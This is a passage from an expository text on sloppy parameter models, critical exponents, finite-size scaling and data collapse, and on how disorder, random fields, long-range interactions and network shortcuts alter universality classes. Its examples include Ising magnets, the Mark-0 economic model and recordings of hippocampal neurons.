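| Diffusion constant | steps^−0.5 | 10 times smaller |
| Lopsidedness | steps^−1.5 | 1,000 times smaller |

This is why the diffusion equation, which has terms only for the first three, describes smoke, ink and pollen equally well. Two kinds of particle with quite different hopping rules soon become hard to tell apart if they have the same drift and diffusion constant.

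The second model is a two-dimensional Ising model on a 64 by 64 grid, held at its critical point. One of its 13 parameters is the magnetic field, and the others set how strongly sites couple to their near neighbours. To coarsen it, Machta and colleagues kept the original model and its parameters but restricted the data to fewer and fewer sites, first the black squares of a checkerboard, then half of those, and so on. The renormalization group instead calculates new parameters for a new model.

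With every site visible, two eigenvalues were much larger than the others, which were all of similar size. One corresponds to the magnetic field and the other to the combination of pulls that shifts the critical temperature. These two barely changed as sites were hidden, while the other 11 shrank at every step, the slowest by about half. The two large eigenvalues correspond to the relevant parameters of the Ising model, and the other 11 to parameters that shrink under repeated coarse-graining. This match requires the relevant parameters to grow fast enough under coarse-graining to make up for the loss of data, as both do in this model.

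Both models became sloppy only when the observations were coarse compared with the scale at which the rules operate. Machta and colleagues conclude that models of cells are sloppy because experiments usually measure collective behaviour. But they acknowledge that many other fields lack the clear ratio between the two scales that explains the effect in physics, and have no systematic way of coarsening their models.

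### The shape of a model's predictions

Eigenvalues describe small changes around one set of parameter values. To describe all possible values at once, Mark Transtrum, Machta and James Sethna treat the predictions as a geometrical object, the model manifold. In the radioactive example, each pair of rates gives three predicted readings, which are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. The points for all possible pairs form a curved surface, and fitting the model means finding the point on it closest to the data.

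The surface has three edges. On the first, the two rates are equal. On the second, one rate is infinite, so its substance vanishes at once. On the third, one rate is zero, so its substance never decays. Each edge is a model with one parameter instead of two. The point for rates 1 and 1.2 lies very close to the first edge, which is why a single rate of 1.09 fits so well.

The manifold of a model with many parameters is typically much longer in some directions than in others, a shape Quinn and colleagues call a hyperribbon. They prove that this shape must arise when the model's predictions change smoothly with time or another experimental condition and its errors follow a bell curve. A smooth curve that has to pass through a few known points can vary little between them, so each further measurement leaves less for the parameters to change, however many there are.

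The thin directions suggest a way to simplify a model. The manifold boundary approximation method, which Transtrum and Peng Qiu introduced in 2014, starts at the best fit and follows the straightest path along the manifold in the sloppiest direction until it reaches an edge. Near the edge, some parameters tend to zero or infinity, often together and in a fixed relation. The modeller works out the equations in that limit, which have one parameter fewer, then fits them again and repeats the process until another step would spoil the fit. Newtonian mechanics is the same kind of limit of special relativity, reached when the speed of light is infinite. The method can miss useful simplifications that do not lie on an edge. For example, setting an interaction between magnetic units to zero simplifies a model, but zero is not an edge because interactions can be positive or negative.

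### An artificial economy with 14 parameters

Economists have tried the same analysis on agent-based models, which simulate many individual firms or households. *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models* (Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues, 2021) uses a 14-parameter version of Mark-0, a model in which firms follow simple rules for setting prices, wages and production. A firm hires workers when demand exceeds its output, fires workers when it does not, and goes bankrupt when its debts grow too large.

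Earlier work had found four regimes in the model: full employment, a steady residual level of unemployment, total collapse, and an economy that mostly does well but suffers recurring crises without any outside shock. Naumann-Woleske and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for the simulated unemployment rate in three of these regimes. Parameters that move the economy from one regime to another dominated the stiffest directions. These included the speed of hiring relative to firing and how strongly loan interest rates affect that ratio. The analysis also identified a parameter that the earlier study had missed, the share of their money that households tend to spend.

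A single step in the stiffest direction took the economy from full employment to residual unemployment. A step from residual unemployment took it most of the way to collapse, and a step from total collapse led to recurring crises. Steps of the same size in the sloppiest direction changed almost nothing.

The researchers turned this into a search program that repeatedly finds the stiffest direction and takes a step in it. With only two parameters free to vary, the best run found all four regimes within eight steps, although a standard sampling method needed about the same amount of computation. With all 14 free, one run missed the full-employment regime and another never left the residual-unemployment regime. The program compared unemployment figures point by point, so a small shift in the timing of crises could register as a larger change than a new regime. The researchers expect the method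 to do better relative to sampling as the number of parameters grows, but these runs do not show that it does.

The economy remains hard to forecast despite these results. Small errors matter most along the stiff directions in Mark-0, and Bouchaud (2024) warns in *Navigating through Economic Complexity* that near a boundary between regimes, a slight change in a parameter can transform the outcome. He also reports that the regimes persist when the model's details change, but the locations of the boundaries depend on those details. Critical temperatures in physics depend on details in the same way. A government could learn from such a model which quantities to watch, but it would still have to find out how close they were to the boundary.

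### When a few combinations are not enough

The number of stiff directions depends on what one measures. Transtrum, Hart and Qiu (2014), in *Information topology identifies emergent model classes*, consider an instrument that can tell the two kinds of radiation apart and so measures their difference as well as their sum. With measurements at the same three times and with the same errors, the eigenvalues become 0.46 and 0.26. Their ratio falls from 280 to less than 2, and the readings determine both rates to within about 0.02, although the substances and the law of decay are the same.

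The spread of the eigenvalues also depends on the values of the parameters. If *b* is 5 instead of 1.2, the second substance is almost gone by the first reading, the stiff direction is almost entirely *a*, and the ratio of the eigenvalues rises to about 13,000. In *What Can We Learn from Global Sensitivity Analysis of Biochemical Systems?*, Kent, Neumann and colleagues (2013) responded to this problem by testing biological models over a wide range of parameter values instead of at a single point. Units matter too, since expressing one rate per millisecond instead of per second changes the eigenvalues without changing any prediction. Transtrum, Machta and Sethna reply that the widths of the manifold do not depend on units, and that the square roots of the eigenvalues approximate those widths well when the parameters are expressed as logarithms.

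One usually cannot simplify a model by picking out its two or three most important parameters. In the cell models, the stiff directions combined many parameters, so fixing the supposedly unimportant ones at wrong values could ruin the predictions. The stiffest directions in the economic models were closer to single parameters. In Mark-0, one parameter dominated each of the stiffest directions, and in several of the standard equilibrium models used for monetary policy, the stiffest direction was almost exactly one parameter, usually one describing outside shocks.

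A sloppy direction can become important under new conditions, which is the most serious problem for forecasting. The model with a single rate of 1.09 matches the radioactive sample at times 1, 2 and 3, but by time 20 it predicts only a third of the true amount. By then the slower substance makes up nearly all of what is left, so its own rate matters more than the average. Forecasts are much safer for conditions between those already observed than for conditions beyond them.

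Critics of sloppiness pointed out that better experiments could remove it. In 2010 Joshua Apgar and colleagues searched more than 160,000 possible experiments on Brown's model of the growth-factor response and found five that together should determine all 48 parameters to within 10%. White, Tolman and colleagues tested this approach in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (2016). They fitted the 48-parameter model to data from a more detailed model with 70 parameters, which stood in for real cells and broke each enzyme reaction into its separate steps.

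The five experiments determined the parameters accurately. But the simpler model then predicted less well than when its parameters were almost unknown, because the experiments had been chosen to reveal fine details, including some that the model leaves out. White and colleagues found the same with models of DNA repair. Their result supports the defenders' advice to aim for good predictions rather than exact parameters. Forecasters face a similar risk, since conditions that nobody designed, such as a new drug or a financial crisis, could also expose details that their models leave out.

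Defenders also argue that sloppiness is not merely a sign of missing data or of fast and slow processes in the same model. Gutenkunst and colleagues still found sloppiness when they assumed complete data on every molecule. When they set all the rates and concentrations in Brown's model to 1, which removes any built-in difference in speed, the eigenvalues still spanned a factor of about 100,000. Precise enough data can also determine all the parameters of a sloppy model, as measurements of the cosmic background radiation do for the standard model of the early universe.

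### Sloppiness without universality

Gutenkunst and colleagues call sloppiness "universal" because many models share a pattern of eigenvalues, whereas models in the same universality class predict the same numbers, such as critical exponents. A smooth curve with many adjustable parameters is enough to produce a sloppy pattern, without a critical point, a fixed point or any resemblance to another system. In the Ising model, the renormalization group gives exactly two relevant parameters. The eigenvalues of a typical sloppy model decrease gradually, so the number that matter depends on how precise a prediction one wants.

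A close fit with two or three numbers, whether to a cell or to a group of language-model agents, is therefore not evidence that the system belongs to a class whose other members can be studied in its place. For example, Naumann-Woleske and colleagues found that both Mark-0 and the equilibrium models of the economy are sloppy. But in the equilibrium models, a central bank that reacts strongly enough to inflation keeps the economy stable, while in Mark-0, as Bouchaud reports, a central bank that reacts too strongly causes periods of high unemployment.

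## How can one tell from data which universality class a system belongs to?

Assigning a system to a universality class means measuring its critical exponents and scaling functions. This is difficult because exponents describe infinite systems close to a critical point, while every simulation, flock and electorate is finite.

### Why a finite system has no true transition

A finite Ising grid has a finite number of configurations, and the probability of each one changes smoothly with temperature. Any average over them therefore changes smoothly too, so it cannot have a kink or become infinite. On a grid of *L* by *L* units, the correlation length grows as the temperature approaches its critical value, but it stops growing when it is about as long as the grid. The grid therefore shows a crossover, a smooth change between two kinds of behaviour, and its susceptibility has a rounded peak slightly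 to one side of the true critical temperature.

Finite-size scaling, which Michael Fisher developed in the early 1970s, is a way to estimate exponents from how such measurements change with *L*. Near the critical point, the susceptibility and the correlation length both follow power laws, so the susceptibility is proportional to the correlation length raised to the power *x*, where *x* is the susceptibility exponent divided by the correlation-length exponent. At the peak, the correlation length is about *L*, so the height of the peak is proportional to *L*^*x*. For the two-dimensional Ising model, the two exponents are 1.75 and 1, so *x* is 1.75.

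A narrow range of sizes makes *x* hard to measure. Doubling *L* from 10 to 20 makes the peak 3.36 times higher if *x* is 1.75, and 4 times higher if *x* is 2. If each height has an error of 10%, the estimate of *x* has an error of about 0.2, nearly as large as the difference of 0.25 between the two values. Increasing *L* from 10 to 160 would raise the peak 128-fold if *x* is 1.75 and 256-fold if *x* is 2, and the same errors in height would leave *x* uncertain by only 0.05.

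In two dimensions, an exponent of 2 usually means that the transition is discontinuous. The whole population then jumps between two states, and its fluctuations grow in proportion to the number of units, *L*². However, Borgs, in *The crossover from first to second-order finite size scaling*, describes how a system that jumps can follow the scaling of a continuous transition while its correlation length is large compared with the grid. Small simulations are one reason physicists long disputed whether flocks order smoothly or with a jump.

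### Finding the critical point and collapsing the data

Finite-size scaling describes the whole curve as well as its peak. Near the critical point, what matters is how *L* compares with the correlation length, so the susceptibility follows

χ(*T*, *L*) = *L*^*x* · *f*(*tL*^*y*).

Here *t* is the fractional distance from the critical temperature, negative below it, and *y* is 1 divided by the correlation-length exponent. Systems in the same class have the same scaling function *f*, apart from constants that stretch the axes, if their samples have the same shape and boundaries.

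To use this formula, one needs the critical temperature. Kurt Binder proposed a quantity in 1981 that locates it without any knowledge of the exponents:

*U* = 1 − ⟨*m*⁴⟩ / (3⟨*m*²⟩²),

where the angle brackets stand for averages over many observations. Far above the critical temperature, *m* follows a bell curve around 0, for which ⟨*m*⁴⟩ is three times ⟨*m*²⟩², so *U* is 0. Far below it, *m* stays close to one of two opposite values, the ratio is 1, and *U* is 2/3. The powers of *L* in the numerator and denominator cancel, so *U* depends only on *tL*^*y*. At the critical temperature *t* is 0, and *U* has the same value for every size.

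Curves of *U* against temperature for different sizes therefore cross near the critical point. The value of *U* at the crossing also helps identify the class. For grids whose opposite edges are joined, it is about 0.611 for the square Ising model and 0.465 for the cubic one.

*A model project for reproducible papers* (2014) simulates the square model with *L* from 8 to 256. The susceptibility peaks give a rough critical temperature of 2.275, with temperature measured as 1/*J*. Extrapolating the crossings to infinite size gives 2.26934 ± 0.00006. This differs from Onsager's exact value of 2.26919 by less than 0.01%, although the difference is about two and a half times the stated error.

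The exponents then come from a data collapse:

1. Measure the susceptibility for several sizes, at many temperatures near the crossing, with an error for each measurement.
2. Guess the critical temperature, *x* and *y*.
3. For each measurement, plot the susceptibility divided by *L*^*x* against *tL*^*y*.
4. Calculate how far the points lie from a single curve, compared with their errors.
5. Adjust the guesses until this distance is as small as possible.
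6. Leave out the smallest size and repeat, to see whether the answers change.

With the correct exponents for the two-dimensional Ising model, including *y* = 1, a grid with *L* = 64 at 1% above the critical temperature and a grid with *L* = 128 at 0.5% above it have the same *tL*^*y*, 0.64. The larger grid's susceptibility is 3.36 times as high, and dividing each susceptibility by its grid's *L*^1.75 makes the two points coincide.

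Harada (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in the Scaling Analysis of Critical Phenomena*, automated the procedure, assuming only that the scaling function is smooth. With *L* = 64, 128 and 256, the method gave *x* = 1.74 ± 0.02. Harada then simulated a triangular grid, which has a different critical temperature. Stretching the horizontal axis by a single factor of 1.748 made the curve of *U* for the square grid fit the triangular one. A match along the whole curve is stronger evidence of a shared class than a matching exponent.

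### Convincing collapses with wrong exponents

The scaling formula is exact only for very large *L*. On smaller grids, irrelevant parameters have not faded and add corrections to scaling. Suppose the true *x* is 1.75, but the peak is lower than the formula predicts by a fraction 2/*L*. The height is then 20% too low at *L* = 10 and 10% too low at *L* = 20, so the peak grows 3.78-fold and *x* appears to be 1.92. Between *L* = 80 and 160, the same calculation gives 1.77. Measuring the small grids more precisely would not help, because the error comes from the grids' size.

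Beach, Wang and Sandvik (2005) showed this in *Data collapse in the critical region using finite-size scaling with subleading corrections*, using three-dimensional Ising grids between 4 and 14 units across. The simple formula, without correction terms, gave a critical temperature of 4.500 ± 0.002 and a correlation-length exponent of 0.60 ± 0.01. Other simulations put the temperature at 4.5115, almost six stated errors away. Adding the correction terms gave 4.5114 ± 0.0002 and 0.625 ± 0.001. The new temperature agrees with the other simulations, but the accepted exponent is now 0.630, so the stated error on the exponent was still too small. Beach and colleagues warn that data "can sometimes be shoehorned into collapse with *incorrect* parameters".

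A good-looking collapse can also leave the exponents undetermined. In *Avalanche Spatial Structure and Multivariable Scaling Functions* (2011), quite different pairs of exponents give similar collapses because only a combination of them affects the plot, much as in a sloppy model. *Two temperature scales in the Ising model on the {5,4} hyperbolic lattice* (2026) reports curves that fall on top of one another, but the factor by which they must be stretched has not settled into a power of *L* even at the largest size, so the paper gives no exponent.

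For these reasons, physicists no longer rely on judging a collapse by eye. Bhattacharjee and Seno's *A Measure of data-collapse for scaling* uses the data for each size in turn as the reference curve and averages the distance of the other points from it. The exponents that minimise this distance are the estimates, and the sharpness of the minimum gives their errors. A later measure by Jérôme Houdayer and Alexander Hartmann divides the squared distances by the squared errors, so a successful collapse scores about 1. A much higher score means the curves differ by more than chance would explain, while a low score shows only that the measurements are not precise enough to tell them apart.

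One exponent is rarely enough to identify a class. In three dimensions, *x* is about 1.96 both for Ising magnets and for Heisenberg magnets, whose moments can point in any direction. Their correlation-length exponents differ more, at about 0.63 and 0.71 respectively. Beach and colleagues measured this exponent as 0.715 ± 0.002 for a two-layer quantum magnet, which places it with the Heisenberg magnets.

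### Testing a power law in a single data set

Outside physics, researchers often cannot change the size of a system or move it through a transition. They may instead look for power laws in a single data set, because quantities such as the sizes of patches follow power laws at a critical point. A power-law distribution forms a straight line on logarithmic axes, but many other distributions form a roughly straight line too.

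Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. Fitting a line to the histogram gave 1.5, with a stated error of only 0.1. Their alternative has three parts:

- Choose the cut-off above which the data most resemble a power law, and find the exponent that makes the data above it most probable.
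- Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law and fit each one in the same way. Reject the power law if no more than 10% of them fit worse than the real data.
- Compare the fit with alternatives, such as the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

Clauset and colleagues applied this method to 24 data sets that people had conjectured to follow power laws. Seven failed the second part. Only the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick* fitted a power law well and every alternative badly. Clauset and colleagues could rule out the log-normal for just one of the 24.

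Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter were still more sceptical in a 2012 *Science* article, covered in Physics World's *pondering the power law*. As a rule of thumb, they ask for a straight line over at least a hundredfold range on both axes. Even a statistically sound power law, they argue, is not evidence of universality without a theory of what produces it, since many mechanisms can produce the same exponent. Simulations of the Ising model often cover less than a hundredfold range of sizes, but the renormalization group predicts their exponents in advance.

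The statistical tests can also be too strict, because they assume independent observations. In *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, Gerlach and Altmann (2019) built a sequence that follows a power law exactly in the long run, but in which each value depends on the one before. The standard test rejected the law almost every time. In a sequence of 100,000 values, only about 245 were effectively independent, and random samples no larger than that passed as often as they should. After a similar correction, Gerlach and Altmann could no longer reject the usual law for earthquake magnitudes, but they still rejected a power law for the connections of the Internet. The problem is serious near a critical point, where correlations are strongest. But passing the test with 245 values is weak support for a power law, since Clauset and colleagues found that small samples from other distributions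 pass too.

### Scaling without a critical point

Even genuine scaling does not require a phase transition. In *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019) applied data collapse to the numbers of links per node in about 200 networks, using random samples of each network as smaller versions of it. Many of the networks passed this test, and so did an artificial network grown by adding nodes that tend to link to well-connected ones, a process with no critical point.

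The brain is a harder case. For *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons* (2018), Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues recorded 1,485 cells in the hippocampus of a mouse running along a virtual track. Because neurons connect over long distances, the researchers grouped cells by correlation instead of position. They added the activity of the two most correlated cells, then of the next most correlated pair, and so on until every cell had a partner. They then paired the pairs, and repeated the process up to clusters of 256 cells.

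The logarithm of the probability that a whole cluster is silent was proportional to the cluster's size raised to the power 0.87, and the distribution of activity did not approach a bell curve in larger clusters. If the cells were independent, the logarithm would be proportional to the size itself, and the distribution would approach a bell curve. The results agreed across three mice, and simulated cells that responded only to the mouse's position did not reproduce them. Meshulam and colleagues concluded that a non-trivial fixed point describes the network, just as one describes a system at a critical point.

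Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman (2020), in *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems*, reproduced most of this with 1,024 simulated neurons that do not interact. Each neuron has its own random sensitivities to ten hidden inputs that drift over time, such as the animal's level of arousal. The table compares the simulation with one of the recordings.

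| What changes with cluster size | Power in the recording | Power in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of activity | 1.40 ± 0.06 | 1.37 ± 0.01 |
| Logarithm of the probability of silence | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.84 ± 0.01 |
| Spread of correlations within a cluster | 0.71 ± 0.06 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Time over which activity stays correlated | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.27 ± 0.01 |

The match is imperfect, especially in the last row, although the power in that row varied considerably between recordings. The simulation needed at least five hidden inputs, and they had to reach at least half of the cells. It shows only that these measurements cannot determine whether the hippocampus is near a critical point. Morrell and colleagues expect the same signatures in any population whose members are mostly inactive and respond to several hidden influences, including a social one.

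Hidden inputs can also produce Zipf's law, in which the frequency of a state is inversely proportional to its rank. Thierry Mora and William Bialek argued in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010) that this law is a signature of criticality. Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta showed in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (2013) that the law arises whenever many units respond to a hidden variable that varies widely enough.

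For example, suppose that 100 independent units each take the value +1 with the same probability, which is redrawn at random between 0 and 1 before each observation. The number of +1s is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. There are 31 million times as many patterns with twenty +1s as with ten, so any particular pattern with twenty is 31 million times rarer, and it ranks about 41 million times lower when patterns are listed by frequency. Frequency therefore falls nearly in inverse proportion to rank, although the units do not interact.

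By contrast, a mean-field critical point is unlikely to produce Zipf's law in observable data because its fluctuations are too small, according to *Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components* (2023).

Shared inputs can also make finite-size scaling misleading. They move the average of the whole population by an amount that does not shrink as the population grows. The susceptibility, which is proportional to the number of units times the variance of their average, then grows as *L*² on a square grid. It therefore grows fourfold between *L* = 10 and *L* = 20, as it does at a discontinuous transition, but at every temperature instead of only near the transition. Schwab and colleagues suggest testing for a hidden input by changing how widely it varies, where an experimenter can control it. The same test would suit language-model agents on a grid, whose exponents researchers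 have begun to measure.

### What a claim of class membership needs

- A control parameter that moves the system between two kinds of behaviour, and curves for different sizes that cross at one value of it.
- Sizes that span at least a factor of ten, and exponents that stay the same when the smallest sizes are left out.
- At least two independently measured exponents, and a third to check them. In two and three dimensions, twice the order-parameter exponent plus the susceptibility exponent should equal the number of dimensions times the correlation-length exponent. For the square Ising model, 2 × 0.125 + 1.75 = 2 × 1.
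- A collapse with a stated error, preferably onto a curve already known from another member of the class.
- Evidence against the nearest rival classes and against a discontinuous transition.
- A comparison with units that do not interact but share the same inputs.

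## What breaks universality?

A system's universality class depends on its dimension, its symmetry and the range of its interactions, and it can also depend on whether its dynamics conserves some total quantity and whether it is in equilibrium. Changing any of these usually changes the exponents. Real populations also differ from the ideal magnet in that their members vary, their contacts are irregular and there may be only a few dozen of them. Most of these differences don't prevent prediction, but they add parameters that must be measured.

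### The features that fix a class

| Feature | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension | Ising model on a square grid, then on a cubic grid | Order-parameter exponent rises from 0.125 to 0.326 |
| Symmetry | Moments on a cubic grid point up or down, then in any direction | Correlation-length exponent rises from 0.630 to 0.711 |
| Range | Units on a cubic grid respond to neighbours, then to everyone | Order-parameter exponent rises from 0.326 to 0.5 |
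| Conservation | Units on a square grid flip singly, then only swap values with neighbours | Doubling the grid's width at the critical point slows relaxation 13-fold instead of 4.5-fold |
| Equilibrium | Ising model on a line, then an epidemic on a line | A transition appears where there was none |

*Phases and phase transitions in disordered quantum systems* (Vojta, 2013) explains that dimension matters because units in higher dimensions have more neighbours, whose fluctuations partly average out. Ising magnets cannot order in one dimension, and they have mean-field exponents above four dimensions. Heisenberg magnets cannot order in one or two dimensions.

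A conservation law affects only how fast the system changes. When neighbours can only swap values, an excess of +1 values has to spread out step by step, but the exponents for the order parameter and the susceptibility stay the same.

The epidemic in the last row is the contact process, in which each infected unit recovers at rate 1 and infects its neighbours at a total rate λ. It is out of equilibrium because the infection cannot return once it has died out. On an infinite line, the infection can persist if λ exceeds about 3.30.

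### Units that interact with different strengths

Quenched disorder means fixed differences between units or connections, such as pulls that are stronger in some places than in others. In 1974 A. Brooks Harris found a way to tell whether such differences change the exponents. Take a system of *d* dimensions slightly above its critical temperature, and divide it into blocks as wide as the correlation length, ξ. Each block has its own local critical temperature, which depends on the average of about ξ^*d* random pulls. Averages of that many random numbers vary in proportion to ξ^(−*d*/2). The distance of the whole system from its critical temperature is proportional to ξ^(−*y*), where *y* is again 1 divided by the correlation-length exponent. Therefore

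(variation between blocks) / (distance from the critical point) ∝ ξ^(*y* − *d*/2).

If *d* times the correlation-length exponent is above 2, this ratio shrinks as the critical point approaches, and the system looks uniform on large scales. If the product is below 2, the ratio grows until some blocks are on one side of the transition and some on the other, so the transition cannot keep its original exponents.

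The product is 3 × 0.630 = 1.89 for the three-dimensional Ising model, so disorder matters, and 3 × 0.711 = 2.13 for the Heisenberg model, so it does not. Simulations support both predictions. Hasenbusch, Parisen Toldin and colleagues, in *Universality class of 3D site-diluted and bond-diluted Ising systems*, removed either random units or random connections from Ising grids. Both changes produced the same new universality class, with a correlation-length exponent of 0.683 ± 0.002. Gordillo-Guerrero and Ruiz-Lorenzo (2007), in *Self-Averaging in the Three Dimensional Site Diluted Heisenberg Model*, removed units from Heisenberg grids and found the same exponents as in the intact model.

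The difference is easy to miss, because in the Ising model the ratio grows by only about 6% each time the correlation length doubles. *Monte Carlo Studies of Three-Dimensional Bond-Diluted Ferromagnets* reports that the exponents for the peak of the susceptibility are 1.966 without disorder and 1.963 with it, so only the correlation-length exponent separates the classes. Disorder also makes corrections to scaling fade more slowly. Shrinking the slowest correction tenfold requires a grid about 16 times wider in the intact model and about 1,000 times wider in the diluted one.

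Disorder of this kind moves the Ising model to another class without adding a parameter to the exponents, since the new fixed point has a fixed amount of disorder. It still limits forecasting, because at the critical point two large samples with different random arrangements have different susceptibilities, and the relative difference does not shrink with size. Clustered differences are more harmful than scattered ones. Vojta reports that if the similarity between distant pulls falls off as one over the distance to the power *a*, with *a* smaller than *d*, then *a* replaces *d* in the criterion. For the Heisenberg model, disorder then matters when *a* is below about 2.8.

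### Units with preferences of their own

Fixed preferences for +1 or −1, which physicists call random fields, are more disruptive. Suppose that most units in a population are −1, and consider a region of width *L* where, by chance, more units prefer +1. If the whole region switches to +1, it gains by satisfying those preferences, but about *L*^(*d*−1) pairs of neighbours across its boundary now disagree. Because the preferences are random, they mostly cancel, so the gain is proportional to the square root of the number of units, *L*^(*d*/2). In 1975, Yoseph Imry and Shang-keng Ma compared this gain with the loss from disagreement at the boundary.

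When a region of width *L* switches sides in three dimensions, the penalty at its boundary grows as *L*² and the gain from matching local preferences grows as *L*^1.5, so weak preferences cannot break up a large majority. On a line, the penalty is the same for every *L*. If each preference is a tenth as strong as the pull between neighbours, regions longer than about 400 units typically gain by switching, and the population splits into patches. In two dimensions, the penalty and the gain grow equally fast, so comparing them does not settle whether a majority survives. *Theory of the Random Field Ising Model* recounts that Michael Aizenman and Jan Wehr later proved that random fields, however weak, prevent any transition in two dimensions or fewer. For Heisenberg magnets, which can lower the energy of a boundary by spreading it over a wide region, the limit is four dimensions.

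A similar comparison applies to discontinuous transitions. In two dimensions or fewer, even weak local differences in which phase is favoured prevent two phases from coexisting on a large scale, and often make the transition continuous.

If everyone responds to everyone, order survives weak preferences, and the mean-field equation needs only one more parameter. Let half the units have a push of +*f* and half a push of −*f*, so that

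*m* = ½ [tanh(*Km* + *f*) + tanh(*Km* − *f*)].

With *f* = 0.5, a unit on its own picks its favourite 73% of the time, and the threshold for a majority rises from *K* = 1 to *K* = 1.27. When *f* exceeds about 0.66, the majority appears with a jump instead of growing smoothly from zero. The average preference is zero throughout, so a forecaster who measured only that would miss these changes. The same could happen in a group of language-model agents with opposite biases.

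### Rare regions and Griffiths phases

Harris's argument concerns typical blocks, but a large system also contains a few very unusual ones. In a magnet with missing atoms, some large regions happen to have none missing. Between this magnet's critical temperature and that of an intact one, these regions order locally while the rest of the magnet does not. Physicists call this range of temperatures a Griffiths phase, after Robert Griffiths, who first analysed it in 1969. In ordinary magnets its effect on quantities such as the specific heat is so weak that Vojta, in *Rare region effects at classical, quantum, and non-equilibrium phase transitions*, knew of no experiment that had confirmed it.

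The effect is much stronger in the contact process, because an infection can survive for a very long time in a favourable cluster. If, at any cluster size, adding ten units makes a cluster ten times rarer but keeps an infection going a hundred times longer, then infections that last a hundred times longer are ten times rarer, and the total amount of infection falls roughly as 1/√*t*. The power depends on these numbers, which change with the infection rate, so it varies continuously with that rate. A power law therefore appears over a range of infection rates instead of at a single critical point.

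In *Griffiths phases on complex networks* (2010), Muñoz, Juhász and colleagues studied infections on random networks of up to ten million nodes, with three links per node on average. They prevented a fraction of the nodes from passing the infection on. When that fraction exceeds two thirds, the remaining nodes form only separate clusters, and the infection always dies out. The number of infected nodes falls as a power law of time if the infection rate is above about 4.5, and faster if the rate is lower.

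Irregular connections can have the same effect even when all nodes are alike. On a ring with random long links, Muñoz and colleagues found power-law decay for infection rates between 2.65 and 2.81. They conjecture that this requires the number of nodes within *l* steps of a given node to grow only as a power of *l*. In most random networks it grows exponentially, which leaves unusual regions too well connected to the rest to behave independently. In *Slow dynamics of the contact process on complex networks*, Ódor (2013) nevertheless found slow decay in tree-like networks with a few highly connected nodes when the links had different strengths.

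In a Griffiths phase, universality no longer determines the exponent of the decay. One can still predict the decay by measuring two rates, the rate at which clusters become rarer with size and the rate at which their infections become longer-lived with size. Prediction of exponents fails completely when rare regions can order on their own, as planes of strongly coupled units can in a three-dimensional Ising magnet. Different parts of the system then order at different temperatures, so there is no single critical point for exponents to describe.

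### Interactions that reach far

Suppose that the pull between two units at distance *r* is proportional to 1/*r*^(*d*+*s*), so that a small *s* means a long reach. There are three ranges:

- If *s* is below *d*/2, the exponents are mean-field. The correlation-length exponent is then 1/*s*.
- If *s* is between *d*/2 and a boundary near 2, the exponents change continuously with *s*.
- Above the boundary, the exponents are those of a system in which only neighbours interact.

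On a line, interactions between neighbours alone never produce order above zero temperature, but longer-range interactions can. The exponent *s* sets how quickly these interactions weaken with distance. *One-dimensional long-range Ising model* (2025) gives mean-field critical exponents for *s* below ½ and critical exponents that vary with *s* between ½ and 1. Systems in this second range still share critical exponents if they have the same *s*, so predicting their behaviour requires measuring one extra parameter.

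Physicists have argued about the upper boundary for decades. Michael Fisher, Shang-keng Ma and Bernard Nickel put it at *s* = 2 in 1972, and J. Sak lowered it in 1973. Sak's value for the two-dimensional Ising model is 7/4, which can be found by working out whether weak long-range pulls matter more or less on larger scales. Two adjacent blocks of width *L* contain about *L*⁴ pairs of units, each with a pull proportional to *L*^−(2+*s*). At the critical point, the tendency of two units a distance *L* apart to agree is proportional to *L*^(−1/4). The product is *L*^(7/4 − *s*), which grows with *L* only if *s* is below 7/4, so the long-range pulls matter on large scales only in that range.

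Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On Sak's criterion for statistical models with long-range interaction*, simulated grids up to 8,192 units wide and found that the class changes at *s* = 2. *Critical aging and relaxation dynamics in long-range systems* (2026) instead cites simulations and several kinds of calculation that support Sak. The main theoretical disagreement is over whether coarse-graining can alter the long-range pull. *Crossover duality for the quantum long-range Ising chain* (2026) follows Sak in holding that it cannot, because coarse-graining generates only short-range corrections, while *The 4-ε Expansion for Long-range Interacting Systems* (2026) calculates corrections that contradict this. For the two-dimensional Ising model, the two sides disagree about a system's class only if *s* is between 7/4 and 2, but the calculated corrections would also alter exponents at smaller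 values of *s* in the varying range. For the related problem of long-range percolation, *Critical long-range percolation II* (2025) says that proving the exact boundary is out of reach of current techniques, even in two dimensions.

Long-range interactions can also protect a majority against fixed preferences. *Random field Ising model* (2011) repeats Imry and Ma's comparison for these interactions. The energy needed to reverse a region of size *L* now grows as *L*^(*d*−*s*), which is faster than the energy gained from the random fields if *s* is below *d*/2.

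### Who is in contact with whom

Random shortcuts between distant units have much the same effect as long-range interactions. *On the properties of small-world network models* considers a ring of Ising units, which never orders, and replaces a fraction of its links with random ones. If the ring is large enough, any fraction above zero produces a transition with mean-field behaviour. *Ising model in small-world networks* reports the same for square and cubic grids.

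This happens because stretches of agreement grow longer as the pull *K* increases. Once a typical stretch contains the end of a shortcut, it influences a randomly chosen stretch elsewhere on the ring, and the stretches act like units that can each interact with any other. With one added shortcut for every 100 units, a ring orders at *K* of about 2. If there are few shortcuts, the mean-field exponents appear only very close to the transition, and farther away the ring behaves like a line.

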